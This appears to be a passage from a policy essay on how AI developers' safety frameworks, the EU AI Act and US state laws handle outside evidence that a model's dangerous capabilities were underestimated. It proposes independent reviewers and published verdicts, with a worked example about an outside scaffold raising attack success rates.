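OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a commitment to "reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". This commitment would cover an outside report, but it mentions only safeguards, and a model that OpenAI judged to lack the dangerous capability may have few. The wording may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

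OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet European and Californian rules, has a more useful trigger for reassessment. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will carry out a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and a serious incident. They don't include a scaffold built by outsiders, but the general wording covers one.

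Two other passages affect how that trigger would work. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. A higher score from an outsider therefore contradicts OpenAI's assessment only if it uses up the safety margin, as the scaffold's score did in the worked example. But OpenAI reviews its most capable models every six months and can skip the update if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". Someone could read that as letting OpenAI skip the update whenever the model's weights are the same, even after outsiders discover that the model can do far more than OpenAI thought.

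Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no requirement to reopen an assessment when outside evidence emerges. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A discovery about a model already in use could therefore wait for the next report. The policy's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a claim about hacking might not contradict anything in the table.

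Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for risk assessment "both before and after deployment", and specifically for a model's first external release and its later versions. A new scaffold for an unchanged model doesn't clearly count as a first release or a later version. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026.

In Europe, the *Code of Practice* (2025) guides companies on meeting their duties under the AI Act. To comply with the Code, OpenAI wrote its "materially undermined" commitment. Outside evidence can also reach regulators through Article 90 of the Act, which lets a panel of independent scientists send the EU's AI Office a qualified alert if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The European Commission may then investigate. A claimant can't issue an alert but can try to convince the panel to send one.

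According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Neither law sets a deadline for rechecking an assessment after a laboratory demonstration.

| Text | What prompts a new look | Would it cover the worked example? |
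| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "New evidence" | Yes, for safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, following the EU code | Basis "materially undermined" | Yes, if OpenAI agrees that it was |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A more capable or riskier new model; otherwise the next risk report | Not before the next report |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | First release and later versions | Not clearly |
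| EU AI Act | A qualified alert | Yes, if the panel issues one |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | No |

A developer could fill the gap by adding one sentence to its policy, promising to rerun the affected tests within 30 days if a reproduced outside result exceeds its own best result by more than a stated margin. Anthropic already accepts a 30-day deadline for analysing some internal models. METR (2025) drafted a template policy, based partly on the EU code, in which developers define trigger points for quick and full evaluations. A reproduced outside result that exceeds the margin could be one of those trigger points.

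When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, its framework also has it record foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. This would be a good solution if OpenAI published those conditions where it was safe to do so, because a claimant could then point to the one that had been met.

### Who should decide

At present, the developer usually decides whether to reopen an assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on the company's risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

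Both companies can gain by dismissing a claim, because that keeps an expensive model on sale, or by amplifying it, because a dangerous model sounds impressive. Anthropic did some of each in its account of the June order, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and the Amazon finding as routine defensive work. Both statements may be accurate, but they also suited the company.

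Governments may also have other motives for making a claim. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether the order reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the type of letter the department used didn't require one.

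An independent reviewer could help, but an objection unrelated to the analysis can easily keep the review from settling the matter, as happened with Moussouris. She was well qualified, having designed bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon and served on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. But Anthropic had chosen her. Kahn writes that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute.

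The open letter asking the government to lift the controls couldn't settle it either. About 100 security professionals signed it, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. The signatures were decent evidence that other models could do similar work and that defenders wanted Fable 5 back, but they added almost nothing to her reading of the report.

Developers, governments and researchers should therefore agree on a list of reviewers before a dispute starts. Anthropic's policy has sensible criteria for the people who review its risk reports. They must be experts with no financial interest in the company, no close personal ties to its staff, and no dependence on companies like Anthropic for their success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, must approve them. But the policy requires these reviews only in limited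 circumstances, such as when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It would be good to require them for disputed outside claims too.

CAISI has the expertise and tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, so it could reasonably judge a dispute between a developer and an academic. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it is not a suitable judge of a dispute about the department's own decision.

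I think the reviewer should decide only whether the finding is real and whether the assumption has failed. Restricting a model also involves costs, law and politics, on which a security expert has no special authority. The developer should remain free to restrict its model immediately, but it should need the reviewer's agreement to close a reproduced claim if the claimant still objects. This would slow dismissals without delaying precautions. It wouldn't prevent a developer from exaggerating a danger, so the reviewer should also check any outside claim that the developer publicly endorses.

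Because qualified reviewers are scarce, the arrangement is practical only for the small number of reports that survive reproduction and remain in dispute.

### Publishing the verdict

Just Security pointed out at the time that the government had not published the June order, its reasons, or its legal basis. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. So the next developer to face such a claim can't tell what would lead to an order or end one.

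A developer should publish its verdict, its reasons and what would lead it to change the verdict. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that papers making safety claims include a claim inventory, which lists each claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and any remaining uncertainty. They also distinguish descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as a statement that a model is safe enough. The developer should separate the two in its verdict, because readers may accept the score but reject the conclusion.

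For the worked example, the developer might publish something like this:

An outside team reported that its scaffold makes our model better at a practice attack. We confirmed this. With the scaffold, the model succeeded in 12 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 50 in our own tests. We had wrongly assumed that outsiders would not get much more from the model than we did, so we no longer conclude that the model is below our 20% threshold. We don't know whether it is above the threshold, but for now we are applying the safeguards we would use if it were. We will make 60 more runs by January 20. If at least 16 succeed, we will record the model as above the threshold. If fewer do, we will keep the safeguards, because we still won't be able to rule out that the model is above it. We would restore our earlier conclusion if an independent reviewer found that the scaffold had given the model the answer.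 We are also rechecking four other tests that used the same methods.

The statement contains nothing that would help an attacker beyond what the outside team had already published. For a more hazardous finding, the developer could leave the task out of the statement and have a confidential reviewer confirm the numbers.

Developers should also publish a verdict when they close a public claim, even if it is only two sentences. Otherwise, the next person to notice the same behaviour will report it again, and nobody outside will know whether the first report was wrong or just ignored.
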